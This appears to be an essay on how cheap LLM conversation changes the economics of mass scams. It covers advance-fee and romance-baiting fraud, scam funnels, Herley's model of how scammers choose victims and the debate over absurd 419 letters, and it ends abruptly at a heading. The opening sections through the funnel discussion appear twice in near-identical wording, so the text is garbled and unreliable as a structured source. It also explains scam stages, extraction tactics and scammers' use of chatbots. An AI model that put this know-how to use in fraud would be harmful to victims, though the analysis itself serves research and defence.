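# How Cheap Automated Conversation Changes the Economics of Mass Fraud

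## How mass scams work and where the effort goes

Mass fraud means making the same dishonest offer to very large numbers of strangers and taking money from the few who believe it. Criminals did this by post and fax before email, and they now also use text messages, dating apps and social media. In 2025 people reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, about 85% of it from fraud, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

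Scammers can easily automate sending the offer, but talking to the people who answer has been much harder to automate. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) identifies the cost of that human labour as the traditional limit on online fraud. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now hold these conversations for cents. The effect on the business depends on how much of a scammer's effort went into talking, which varies a good deal from scam to scam.

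### Advance fees and false romances

In advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a fee to receive something much more valuable that does not exist. The classic form is the "Nigerian" letter, or 419, named after the section of the Nigerian Criminal Code that covers fraud. The writer poses as a lawyer, banker or official who has to move a fortune out of the country, and offers the recipient a share for helping. The writer then asks for money to cover costs. The Richmond Fed's *Nigerian Letter or "419"* lists taxes, transfer fees, legal fees and bribes for officials, all supposedly refundable once the money is out. If the victim pays, the fraudsters invent new problems that need further payments, according to Report Fraud's *419 emails and letters*, a guide from the UK police. Some return later posing as police officers or lawyers who offer to recover the lost money for another fee.

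An advance-fee scam can also involve very little money. Squire studies a version common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, in which a seller offers free furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee through a payment app and never delivers. At $70 per victim, scammers can't afford to hire staff for long conversations with people who might not pay.

Romance baiting is slower and takes far more from each victim. The scammer builds an emotional relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Much of the literature calls this "pig butchering", after fattening an animal before slaughter. In December 2024 INTERPOL urged people to stop using that name because it harms victims. INTERPOL's definition of romance baiting, quoted in Bitdefender's *It's time to stop calling it "pig butchering"*, also includes fake gambling and made-up financial troubles.

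The FBI's figures give a rough idea of how much more romance-baiting takes per victim than advance-fee fraud. In 2025 the bureau received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, with losses of $7.2 billion, or about $117,000 per complaint. Not all of this is romance-baiting, though the FBI's description of a typical case is close to it. The advance-fee category had 7,762 complaints and losses of $156 million, or about $20,000 per complaint. It excludes fake inheritances and lotteries, which the bureau counts separately. Both averages are probably high, since people who lose small sums have little reason to report them to the FBI.

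### From first message to payment

A long scam has three stages: contact, trust-building and extraction. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, call them Hook, Line and Sinker. Other researchers divide the process differently. *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of research on online romance fraud, describes one older model with three stages and another with five, and Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, find seven in their interviews with 26 victims. Three stages are enough to follow the labour, because the kind of work changes from one to the next.

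*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the few day-by-day records of such a scam. It describes a system in which a language model poses as a possible victim on social media, waits for scammers to write first and then keeps them talking. In one case the model played Jason, a 53-year-old software engineer. A stranger on the network Truth Social complimented Jason's posts, claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician, sent a selfie and asked about his age, work and daily routine. After five days of this, at a few messages a day, the stranger proposed moving to WhatsApp or Telegram.

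The pace picked up on WhatsApp. From day 5 to day 10 the scammer wrote every morning, chatted about meals and exercise, and sent photos and short videos. The scammer introduced Bitcoin with a link to a magazine, then talked about a relative's expertise and offered to teach Jason how to invest. Around day 10 the scammer began asking about Jason's account at a cryptocurrency exchange, and on day 12 pressed Jason to install a trading app from outside the official app store. The researchers stalled and ended the conversation after 28 days, by which time the scammer had received nothing.

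Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers. Nobody knows who was typing to Jason, but the insiders' accounts fit the record well. At the contact stage, low-level workers send "wrong number" texts or write from dating and social media profiles. In the first few conversations, they have to find out the target's age, job, family background and investment experience, and the team then decides whether that person is worth more time. In the trust-building stage, workers of the same rank chat with the target daily for weeks or months. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building.

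Senior scammers handle the stage where the victim hands over money. They bring the victim onto a fake investment platform, show some early profits and often let the victim withdraw a little real money, which makes a larger deposit feel safe. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the scammers demand taxes and fees first. A romance-baiting scam therefore tends to end as an advance-fee scam, in which the victim is asked to pay to release imaginary profits rather than a promised Nigerian fortune.

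The scammers then have to collect the money and hide its source. For bank transfers they often need a mule account, a bank or payment account, usually in another person's name, through which criminals move stolen money. Some account holders know what they are doing, but others are victims themselves. The FBI's definitions of romance fraud and employment fraud both include people whom a false partner or employer has drawn into laundering. Cormac Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that thieves may steal bank credentials by the million but must recruit and manage mules to empty the accounts. This work is different from conversation, and a program that chats well does not do it.

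Estimates of how long a scam takes differ widely between studies of scammers and studies of victims. In conversations of at least ten turns, the scammers who wrote to Spokoyny and colleagues' system kept going for an average of 7.8 days and 44 messages. The longest conversation lasted 46 days. With the victims Oak and Shafiq interviewed, scammers spent 3 to 11 months building a bond and another 1 to 7 months pressing for money. I would not treat either set of figures as typical of the other group, because the victims had been through the whole scam, while many of the scammers writing to a fake target presumably gave up or moved on.

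## How mass scams work and where the effort goes

Mass fraud means making the same dishonest offer to very large numbers of strangers and taking money from the few who believe it. Criminals did this by post and fax before email, and they now also use text messages, dating apps and social media. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 at $20.9 billion, about 85% of it from fraud.

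Sending the offer is easy to automate, but talking to the people who answer it has been much harder. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, identifies the cost of that human labour as the traditional limit on online fraud. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now hold these conversations for cents. The effect on the business depends on how much of a scammer's effort went into conversation, which varies a good deal from scam to scam.

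### Advance fees and false romances

In advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a fee to receive something much more valuable, which does not exist. The classic form is the "Nigerian" letter, or 419, named after the section of the Nigerian Criminal Code that covers fraud. The writer poses as a lawyer, banker or official who has to move a fortune out of the country, and offers the recipient a share for helping. The writer then asks for money to cover costs, which the Richmond Fed's *Nigerian Letter or "419"* lists as taxes, transfer fees, legal fees and bribes for officials, all supposedly refundable once the money is out. After a first payment, fraudsters invent new problems that need further payments, according to Report Fraud's *419 emails and letters*, a guide from the UK police. Some return later as police officers or lawyers who offer to recover the lost money, again for a fee.

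An advance-fee scam can also involve a small sum. Squire studies a version common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, in which a seller offers free furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee through a payment app and never delivers. At $70 a time, a scammer can't afford to pay staff for long conversations with people who might not pay.

Romance baiting is slower and takes far more money from each victim. The scammer builds an emotional relationship over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Much of the literature calls this "pig butchering", after the practice of fattening a pig before slaughter. In December 2024 INTERPOL called for people to stop using that name because it harms victims. INTERPOL's definition, which Bitdefender's *It's time to stop calling it "pig butchering"* quotes, also includes fake gambling and made-up financial troubles.

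FBI figures give a rough idea of how much more romance-baiting takes per victim than advance-fee fraud. In 2025 the bureau received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, with losses of $7.2 billion, or about $117,000 per complaint. Not all of these cases are romance-baiting, but the FBI's description of a typical case is close to it. Advance-fee fraud, which the bureau counts separately from fake inheritances and lotteries, had 7,762 complaints and losses of $156 million, or about $20,000 per complaint. Both averages are probably too high, since people who lose small sums have little reason to report them to the FBI.

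### From first message to payment

A long scam has three stages: contact, trust-building and extraction. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) calls them Hook, Line and Sinker. *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of research on online romance fraud, describes one older model with three stages and another with five, while *Hello, is this Anna?* (Oak and Shafiq, 2025) identifies seven from interviews with 26 victims. Three stages are enough to track the labour, because the kind of work changes from one to the next.

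*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the few day-by-day records of such a scam. It describes a system in which a language model poses as a possible victim on social media, waits for scammers to write first and then keeps them talking. One of the model's characters was Jason, a 53-year-old software engineer. A stranger on Truth Social complimented Jason's posts, claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician, sent a selfie and asked about his age, work and daily routine. After five days and only about a dozen messages, the stranger proposed moving to WhatsApp or Telegram.

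The pace picked up on WhatsApp, where the scammer wrote every morning from day 5 to day 10, chatted about meals and exercise, and sent photos and short videos. The scammer brought up Bitcoin by sending a link to a magazine, then mentioned a relative's expertise and offered to teach Jason how to invest. Around day 10 the scammer began asking about Jason's account at a cryptocurrency exchange, and on day 12 pressed Jason to install a trading app from outside the official app store. The researchers stalled and ended the conversation after 28 days without installing anything.

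Nobody knows who was typing to Jason, but the record fits well with the accounts of 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed. Most were low-level workers who had survived trafficking. At the contact stage, low-level workers send "wrong number" texts or write from dating and social media profiles. In the first few conversations they have to find out the target's age, job, family background and investment experience, so the team can decide whether that person is worth more time. Workers of the same rank then chat with the target daily for weeks or months to build trust. In one operation of about 300 people, contact and trust-building occupied 87% of the staff.

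Senior scammers handle the extraction of money. They bring the victim onto a fake investment platform, show some early profits and often let the victim withdraw a little real money, which makes the next, larger deposit feel safe. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the scammers demand taxes and fees first. A romance-baiting scam therefore tends to end as an advance-fee scam, in which the victim pays to release imaginary profits, much as victims of the Nigerian scam pay to release a promised fortune.

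The scammers then have to get hold of the money and hide where it came from. For bank transfers, this often takes a mule account, which is a bank or payment account, often in another person's name, that criminals use to move stolen money. Some account holders know what they are doing, but others are victims themselves. The FBI's definitions of romance fraud and employment fraud both include people whom a false partner or employer has drawn into laundering. A program that chats well does not remove the work of recruiting and managing mules. Cormac Herley (2012) points out in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that thieves may steal bank credentials by the million but still need mules to empty the accounts.

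Estimates of how long a scam takes depend heavily on whether they come from victims or from scammers' conversations with a fake target. When scammers wrote to the system used by Spokoyny and colleagues, conversations of at least ten turns averaged 7.8 days and 44 messages. The longest lasted 46 days. Among the victims Oak and Shafiq interviewed, the bonding alone took 3 to 11 months, and extracting money took another 1 to 7. These victims had gone through the whole scam, while many of the scammers writing to a fake target presumably gave up. Even the shorter conversations took effort. The scammers sent 21,096 messages and received 10,480, and those who gave a cryptocurrency address or payment account typically did so only after about 70 messages.

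Researchers disagree about how much conversation advance-fee fraud involves. Herley treats the 419 letter as labour-intensive, because everyone who replies needs a lot of attention by email and sometimes by phone. Spokoyny and colleagues put advance-fee fraud among the short scams, in which the victim can often pay online before any scammer has done much individual work. Both descriptions can be right, because the term covers both fake parcel charges and promises of a share in a dead minister's fortune. In Squire's simulated furniture sales, where language models played both seller and buyer, the typical buyer who paid did so by the third turn. A 419 victim who pays a series of invented fees may stay in touch with the fraudsters for far longer.

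### The scam funnel

A scam funnel is the sequence from people contacted, to people who reply, to people who stay in conversation, to people who pay. The conversion rate is the share of people at one step who reach the next. For concreteness, here is a funnel in which every number is invented:

| Step | People | Conversion rate from the step before | Work this step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a message | 1,000,000 | | almost none |
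| Reply | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 hour each |
| Stay in conversation | 100 | 10% | 20 more hours each |
| Pay | 5 | 5% | left out here |

Suppose a message costs a hundredth of a cent to send and a worker's time costs $2 an hour. The million messages then cost $100. The replies take 1,000 hours and the lasting conversations another 2,000, so following up costs $6,000, sixty times as much as the mailing. The scammer therefore spends an average of $1,220 for each of the five payments. The five people who pay take up only 105 of the 3,000 hours, so more than 96% of the work is spent on people who never send anything.

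The scammer in this example can easily reach more people. A second million messages would cost only another $100, but they would also bring in another thousand replies, which would take 3,000 more hours to handle. Herley likewise describes real 419 campaigns as ones where the first email costs almost nothing per recipient and the expensive work begins when someone writes back.

### What a language model contributes

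A language model writes a reply to the text it receives. If that text includes the earlier conversation, the reply can draw on it, for example by asking about the sick mother the target mentioned last week. Ordinary software stores the history, sends it to the model with each new message, and can have the model write again after a silence, so no worker has to stay awake or be patient.

Automated conversation also works in many languages. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues reported that workers already use ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, and to draft replies from the chat history. Compound workers handle dozens of chats at once, but a program can manage many more. The FBI warns that investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to the person receiving it.

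Automated conversation still costs money, because providers charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) points out that a scammer who relies on these models pays repeatedly for them to process the conversation, so long chats cost more than short ones. But the sums are small. Squire ran 1,200 complete conversations for at most $18, including both the seller's and the buyer's side. At an invented price of 2 cents an hour, the cost of following up in the funnel above falls from $6,000 to $60, which is less than the cost of sending the messages. Each payment then costs $32 to obtain.

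A cheaper scam is not automatically more harmful. The usual term for the added harm is uplift, the increase in harm an attacker can do with an AI system compared with the best alternative already available. (Squire uses it more narrowly, for the help a model gives to a human scammer, as opposed to a model running the scam itself.) A syndicate that already has trained staff, scripts and translation software therefore gains less from a chatbot than a lone fraudster working in the evenings. If the scammer in the example sends the same million messages and collects the same five payments, the victims lose the same amount, and the $5,940 saved is extra profit. Harm increases when cheap conversation leads the scammer to do something different, such as sending more messages, staying longer with doubtful targets or approaching people who were previously not worth the trouble.

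Herley argued that it makes sense for scammers to send absurd letters because following up replies takes effort, and an absurd letter puts off the people who would waste their time. If following up takes almost no effort, scammers may no longer need to put off sceptical people.

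## Why an obvious scam can pay better than a convincing one

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained the absurd letters with a general model of how criminals choose whom to attack. The model applies to any crime in which each attempt takes time or money. Doctors and radar operators face the same problem of deciding how many false alarms to accept for each real case they catch.

### When it pays to pursue everyone

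Suppose a scammer can reach N people, M of whom are viable targets, meaning they would end up paying if the scammer pursued them. The victim density, d, is M/N. Pursuing a viable target brings in a net gain of G. Pursuing anyone else costs the scammer C, which covers the time spent on conversation and any other expenses. Being rich does not make a person viable. Herley also counts an attempt as a failure if the scammer fools someone but cannot permanently move the money out of their account.

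The scammer cannot see who is viable. Two rates describe how well they choose. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable targets the scammer pursues, and the false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable people the scammer pursues. The population contains d·N viable targets, so the scammer gains G from d·tp·N people. It also contains (1 − d)·N others, so the scammer loses C on (1 − d)·fp·N people. The expected return is the difference:

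E = (d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)·N

A scammer who pursues everyone has tp = 1 and fp = 1. The return is then positive if d·G is greater than (1 − d)·C, which rearranges to:

d > C/(G + C)

If one person in a hundred is viable, answering everyone pays only if a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. In the previous section's invented funnel, five of the 1,000 people who replied went on to pay. Answering the other 995 cost $5,790 in wages, so each payment had to be worth more than $1,158 to cover that cost.

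If failures cost nothing, pursuing everyone is profitable as long as one target is viable. Herley thinks ordinary spam is close to this case, but assumes in the rest of the model that each failure has a cost, C, above zero.

### How a scammer chooses whom to pursue

When pursuing everyone would lose money, the scammer has to choose whom to pursue. Herley supposes that the scammer scores each person on visible traits, such as where they live and work. Viable targets tend to score higher than non-viable ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The scammer sets a cut-off and pursues everyone above it.

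With a very high cut-off, almost nobody qualifies, and both rates are close to zero. As the scammer lowers the cut-off, the first people to qualify include a large share of the viable targets. Those who qualify later are less and less likely to be viable, and once everyone qualifies, both rates are 1. A ROC curve plots the two rates at every cut-off, with fp along the bottom and tp up the side. Choosing people at random gives a straight diagonal line, while a useful score gives a curve above it that rises steeply at first and then flattens out.

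Herley's main example is a selector with 90% accuracy, meaning that if you take one viable target and one non-viable person at random, the viable one has the higher score 90% of the time. The share of the scammer's picks who pay can be much lower than 90%, because when victims are rare, even a good selector picks mostly people who won't.

To find the best cut-off, imagine lowering it very slightly. This raises tp by a small amount, Δtp, and fp by a small amount, Δfp. The change brings in d·N·Δtp more viable targets, worth G each, and (1 − d)·N·Δfp more failures, at a cost of C each. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile until the extra gain equals the extra cost, which happens where the slope of the curve is:

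Δtp/Δfp = (1 − d)/d · C/G

This is the optimal operating point. There are still viable targets below the cut-off, but finding them costs more than they bring in. If victims become rarer, or if a failure costs more relative to what a success earns, the required slope goes up. The scammer then has to move towards the steep part of the curve at the bottom left, where they pursue fewer viable and fewer non-viable targets.

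Herley works through a case where a success is worth nine times what a failure costs. If one person in ten is viable, pursuing everyone exactly breaks even, and the best slope is 1. On the 90% curve, this means pursuing 81.8% of viable targets and 18.2% of everyone else. If only one in a hundred is viable, the best slope is 11, and the shares fall to 34% and 1.3%. In a population of 10,000, that works out as follows:

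| | One in 10 is viable | One in 100 is viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable targets | 1,000 | 100 |
| Viable targets the scammer pursues | 818 | 34 |
| Other people the scammer pursues | 1,638 | 129 |
| Profit | 5,724 × C | 177 × C |

The second column has a tenth as many viable targets as the first, but only 1/24 as many victims and about 1/32 of the profit. A scammer who kept the looser cut-off would catch 82 victims instead of 34 but lose more than 1,000 times C.

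Whenever pursuing everyone is unprofitable, the best slope for this selector is above 1, so even a scammer who knows all the numbers does best by pursuing at most 81.8% of viable targets.

The paper seems to misprint a number needed to reproduce these figures. Herley assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with a mean of 0 for non-viable people and a higher mean for viable ones. The paper gives the higher mean as 1.18 for the 90% selector, but that only gives 80% accuracy. The results above require about 1.81, so Herley probably swapped two digits.

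### Why rare victims are so hard to exploit

The scammer's position gets worse faster as victims get rarer. Take 200 million people, of whom one in 100,000 is viable, and let a success be worth 100 failures. There are 2,000 viable targets. A scammer with the 90% selector should pursue about four of them. With a 95% selector the number is about 70, and with a 99% selector about 640. (Herley's text gives 80 for the 90% selector, which does not fit the paper's own curves. It is close to the figure for the 95% one.)

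Variety among victims has a similar effect, even if nobody becomes more careful. If the viable targets in the one-in-a-hundred example fall into 20 groups, each of which would believe only a different scam, the density of viable targets for each scam is a twentieth of what it was. The best slope then rises from 11 to about 220, and the share of viable targets the scammer pursues falls 17-fold, from 34% to just under 2%.

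Herley considers an extreme case in which everyone would fall for one of 10,000 scams, but each scam works on only one person in 10,000. If one success makes up for 20 failures, a scammer with the 90% selector still does best by catching fewer than 1% of people. This result assumes the scammer is no better at spotting who suits which scam than at spotting victims in general. A scammer who could match people to scams would do much better.

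A very large payoff (a high G) lowers the best slope, but Herley argues that many scammers would run out of money before it arrived. Suppose a success gains 1,000 times what a failure costs, and one person in 10,000 is viable, so the best slope is about 10. Herley calculates that the scammer then finds one victim in every 1,001 attempts on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none in the first 1,000. At $20 an attempt, those 1,000 failures would cost $20,000. A scammer who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all before the first success.

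These odds are too pessimistic because one in 1,001 is the success rate at the cut-off, among the least promising people the scammer still pursues. Averaged over everyone pursued, a scammer using the 90% selector finds one victim in about 413 attempts. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is 9%, and the chance of losing the $10,000 is about 30%.

Still, a 30% chance of ruin is a good reason to be choosier. Herley suggests that a scammer who needs a victim every 20 attempts should work at a slope of about 500 instead of 10, which cuts the share of viable targets they pursue from about 36% to 0.6%. Using the average success rate instead of the rate at the cut-off would raise that share to about 1%, so the argument still holds. Scammers with small budgets have to pass up nearly all of their possible victims, however much each one might pay.

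A more accurate selector would help, but building one takes examples of people who paid. Herley thinks 99% accuracy might require hundreds of them. If one person in 100,000 is viable, a scammer who pursues people at random needs about 20 million attempts to find 200. Examples are easy to collect where victims are common, but accuracy matters much less there, a problem Herley calls a Catch-22. Other criminals are unlikely to share their results, since they compete for the same victims.

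Guessing wrong is expensive. Herley imagines a scammer who believes their selector is 99% accurate when it is 90%, that a success is worth 100 failures when it is worth 20, and that one person in 1,000 is viable when it is one in 10,000. This scammer takes in almost 7,000 times less than expected. Even that is generous, because Herley's calculation still gives the scammer the best cut-off for the true conditions. (The same sensitivity to density is behind Herley's proposal that defenders feed scammers false targets.)

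### The letter as a selector

Someone sending a million emails can't score the recipients in advance, because they usually have little more than an address, which doesn't reveal whether its owner is likely to believe a stranger. Herley's solution is self-filtering, in which people sort themselves by how they react to the email. The scammer answers almost everyone who writes back, so the wording determines which people the scammer pursues. Only the most persuadable people answer an implausible email.

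Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, 20 of whom are viable. Each success brings in $2,000 and each failure costs $20.

| | Convincing letter | Absurd letter |
|---|---|---|
| Viable targets who reply | 10 | 5 |
| Other people who reply | 2,000 | 100 |
| Gain from successes | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of failures | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$20,000 | $8,000 |

The convincing letter brings in twice as many victims but still loses money. Its five additional victims are worth $10,000, while its 1,900 additional failures cost $38,000, or $20 each. If each failure cost $2 instead, the convincing letter would earn more than the obvious one.

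Herley likewise predicts that a less outlandish version of the real letters would get more replies, including more from viable targets, but make less money. People who have seen the outlandish letter before, or who look it up or ask a relative about it, drop out before the scammer spends any time or money on them.

On one website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country, such as Ghana or Senegal. Herley doubts that scammers name these countries out of stupidity, because the scam takes skill, and people who invent corrupt officials and wicked in-laws would probably think to lie about the country too. Herley also doubts that they name Nigeria because they need to collect the money there, since a scammer could arrange to collect a large enough sum somewhere else.

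The idea caught on quickly. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2012), in *Why Nigeria?*, explained it approvingly as a problem of false positives. Marginal Revolution's *Spam and the separating equilibrium* (2012) connected it to the economic concept of a separating equilibrium, in which different types of people make different choices and so reveal their type.

Herley's argument is about the story scammers tell and the country they name. Herley never mentions spelling mistakes, but some retellings went further. Reid (2019), in *The clever reason scammers can't spell*, on a University of St Andrews IT page, traces the idea that spelling mistakes help scammers back to Herley. An answer in The Independent's *Let me ask you this* (2014) calls the giveaways in scam emails completely deliberate and cites the same research.

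### Do scammers write absurd letters on purpose?

Scammers' behaviour later in the conversation is a reason to doubt that their mistakes are deliberate. For *The gift of the gab*, Van Der Zee, Clayton and Anderson (2019) replied to fake adverts for flats on the UK pages of Craigslist and had 44 email conversations with the scammers, ending each one before sending any money. In 98% of the conversations, the scammer made more than one spelling or grammar mistake. Some scammers signed with a different name from the one they had first given, and one sent the same email three times. In a quarter of the conversations, the scammer never made clear how the victim was supposed to pay or how much. An attempt to filter out people who won't pay doesn't explain that omission, because it would also lose people who were ready to pay.

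All of these scammers who had several conversations with the researchers reused scripted emails, and more than half sent some without adding the recipient's name. Van Der Zee and colleagues suggest that a successful first email may depend more on copying and pasting than on skill with language.

Radu Umbres makes a similar point about the Nigerian letter in Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*. A few Nigerians presumably succeeded with it early on, and their relatives and friends copied them. This would also explain why so many other letters mention neighbouring countries, since family and ethnic ties cross those borders. Newcomers reuse the old format because it is free and they have little money to develop a different one.

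Copying does not rule out self-filtering. If scammers tend to copy whatever earns the most, an absurd letter could spread because it works as a filter, without anyone understanding why. Herley likewise expects scammers to find the best operating point mostly by trial and error, not mathematics. But trial and error faces the Catch-22 that Herley describes. If victims are very rare, a scammer testing two wordings may have to handle thousands of replies before receiving enough payments to tell which works better. A large group that shares its results could learn faster than one person.

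The most serious gap in this debate is that nobody has success rates for different wordings. Umbres calls this perhaps the weakest point in Herley's proposal. Counting letters shows what scammers send, but the most common letter may not be the most profitable. Beginners may be sending large numbers of Nigerian stories that hardly ever work, while a smaller number of better scammers earn more with other stories.

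*The Economics of Scams* (Miles and Pyne, 2017) models a market in which low-ability scammers alert potential victims by failing, which makes it harder for high-ability scammers to succeed. In this model, partial law enforcement can even increase the number of victims, because it removes mainly the incompetent scammers whose failures serve as warnings. An absurd letter in such a market is simply a bad one, and it also hurts more skilled competitors.

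Newer catalogues have the same gap. For *Trend and Emerging Types of "419" Scams*, Falade (2023) read 1,300 emails that a scam-reporting website had listed for May 2023 and sorted them into 27 types. The most common type, business and partnership proposals, is the closest to the classic Nigerian letter, but it made up only 195 of the emails. Many others announced a prize or threatened to release an embarrassing video. Falade found the same stories in emails that seemed to come from different scammers, which fits well with copying. One story was about a widow in hospital with a fortune to give away, whose illness varied between emails. Falade also notes that the emails don't show whether anyone replied. A catalogue of reported emails probably also overrepresents obvious scams, since people can only report scams they recognise.

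### Other reasons to mention Nigeria

Scammers may name Nigeria simply because it is convenient. Some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and Umbres recalls a story in which fraudsters received an American in government offices, one of them posing as a minister. A Nigerian pretending to be Romanian would have trouble arranging such a meeting, or even sending convincing documents. Nigeria also suits the plot because foreigners have heard of both its oil wealth and its corruption.

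Umbres proposes checking whether many scammers from other countries pretend to be Nigerian. If they do so despite the inconvenience, that would give Herley some support. There are hints that they might. According to a report that Marginal Revolution quotes, most of these schemes start outside Nigeria, including in the United States. *The '419 Scam'*, an essay on the fraud and its portrayal in Western media, cites 2010 research for the claim that most 419 traffic no longer comes from West Africa.

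But neither source compares the true and claimed origins of the same emails, as the test requires. Even a positive result would be ambiguous, as Umbres admits, because a scammer from anywhere might choose Nigeria for its associations with oil and corruption.

The letters may also be written to sound convincing, at least to some readers. In a 2002 interview with Wired, which The Independent quotes, a man who said he had written such letters described being told to write "like a classic novelist" so that he would sound educated and upper-class. According to Techdirt's *I Was A Nigerian Email Scammer…* (2002), his only job in a family business was to write the letters. The interview would be strong evidence if it were reliable, but a reader's comment under Museum of Hoaxes' *Interview with a Nigerian Bank Scammer* (2002) reproduces a notice from Wired that it could not confirm some of the sources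 in stories by the same reporter.

In *Problematic Empowerment*, Burrell (2008) describes how scammers present dramatic stereotypes of Africa through stories of political turmoil, corruption and personal tragedy. A story that seems absurd to one reader may match what another expects to hear from Africa.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant who studied 419 emails for years with the linguist Harriet Ottenheimer, goes further in a reply to Herley. They report that the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors and bankers. Davi Ottenheimer describes them as confident, successful people and argues that a story about Africa triggers a bias that gets around their usual defences.

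Much of this is compatible with the model, which only requires that a high proportion of the people who answer the letter will pay. A confident banker can be a viable target just as a naive pensioner can. But Ottenheimer and Herley disagree about what would happen if the scammer moved the story to Switzerland. Herley expects more replies from viable targets and many more from everyone else. If Ottenheimer is right that the African setting draws these victims in, fewer of them should reply. An experiment could in principle show who is right, but carrying it through to payment would be a crime.

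Ottenheimer also calls Herley's argument a tautology, like saying you can catch fish with worms because some fish bite worms. This seems unfair, because Herley predicts that the bait that attracts the most fish, including the most good ones, is the wrong bait to use, and that prediction could easily turn out to be false.

By November 2002, according to The Vindicator's *INTERNET 'Nigerian scam' has new look, victims*, many scammers had swapped names like Princess Rose Ike for ones like Dr. Peter Newton, because readers had learned to delete emails from the exotic ones. Self-filtering would suggest the opposite, since a scammer who wanted to put off experienced readers would keep the exotic names. But about a decade later, Herley found that most letters in the catalogue still mentioned Nigeria, so any move towards plausibility was incomplete.

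### What experiments have tested

Markus Jakobsson and Ting-Fang Yen tested part of the argument in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?* They showed 107 people eight emails, seven of them scams, and asked them to pick the main risk in each from a list. They counted an answer as naive if it suggested that the person was at high risk, for instance because they saw no danger. The two emails that people judged correctly most often were traditional Nigerian scams. For four scams that targeted their recipients more closely, for example by replying to an advert the recipient had placed, 42% to 63% of answers were naive.

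So the traditional letter does put most people off, as Herley assumes. The filter explanation also requires that the few who believe it are more likely to pay than people who believe a better letter, which the experiment cannot test. Jakobsson and Yen think deterring sceptics probably still works for some frauds, since scammers would otherwise have stopped doing it, but that reasoning is weak if beginners keep copying a format that does not work. Jakobsson and Yen also believe that more realistic scams, which don't tip off the victim, are replacing this type.

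An obvious letter has another drawback that Herley leaves out. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *Far-Fetched Scams Separate the Gullible from Everyone Else* (2012), a contributor to the spam filter SpamAssassin remarks that the comical wording is easy for software to detect. Spam filters block the email for viable and non-viable people alike, so the scammer loses victims and avoids no more failures than a random cut in the mailing list would prevent.

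Jakobsson and Yen found signs that credible scam emails are more likely to reach the inbox. They sent 427 old scam emails to test accounts set to reply automatically with thanks. On Gmail, the automatic reply worked for only one of three accounts. That account received 90% of the emails in its inbox, and the other two received 2%. With so few accounts, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that senders who get replies also get past the filter more often. If so, a letter designed to discourage replies would reach fewer people.

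Using a single figure for C is also a problem, because someone who backs out after two emails takes up far less of the scammer's time than someone who backs out after weeks. The mention of Nigeria mostly deters people who know about the scam, and many of them would presumably have recognised it within an email or two anyway, once the fortune came up. The people who waste the most time are those who believe the story until they have to pay, and they may well answer the absurd letter too. If so, the filter mainly removes people who would have backed out early, and saves the scammer less than an average cost per failure would suggest.

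### If the letter is just a bad letter

The formulas hold regardless of why scammers send such letters. As long as failed attempts use up resources and pursuing everyone would lose money, scammers have to ration their effort, and an off-putting first message is only one way to do it. In the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, scammers ration effort during the conversation, and the most skilled take over only for the final stage, when a mistake could waste weeks of work.

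Rental scams fit the model even though their adverts try to look normal. Everyone who answers one is already looking for a flat, and people moving from another city may have to rent without a viewing. Victim density is therefore probably much higher among the replies than on a list of random email addresses. The conversations Van Der Zee and colleagues had with scammers lasted only about four or five emails each, many of them scripted, so a failed attempt wastes little effort. When d is high and C is low, a scammer has little reason to discourage anyone from replying. The researchers estimate that this type of fraud takes £2 million to £10 million a year in the UK, and conclude that advance-fee fraud has moved well beyond implausible stories aimed at the exceptionally gullible.

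Herley takes the absurd wording as a sign that scammers are very sensitive to the cost of failures, and that their business is more precarious than people tend to assume. That inference would fail if most scammers were copying an old format, because the wording would then not be evidence of their costs. The wording would also be a poor indicator of changes in those costs. Scammers might keep sending the old letters for years out of habit, even after conversation became cheaper. Better-written letters could also appear without any change in the cost of handling replies, because a beginner had asked a chatbot to improve the text.

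## The case that cheap conversation makes filtering unnecessary

In Herley's model, scammers turn people away only because failed attempts cost something. If language models bring that cost close to zero, a scammer can talk to everyone who answers, and a letter that puts people off only reduces the number of victims. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, made this argument a few months after ChatGPT came out. Others have since extended it to elaborate frauds that used to be worth running only against rich targets.

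### Persuasion as the bottleneck

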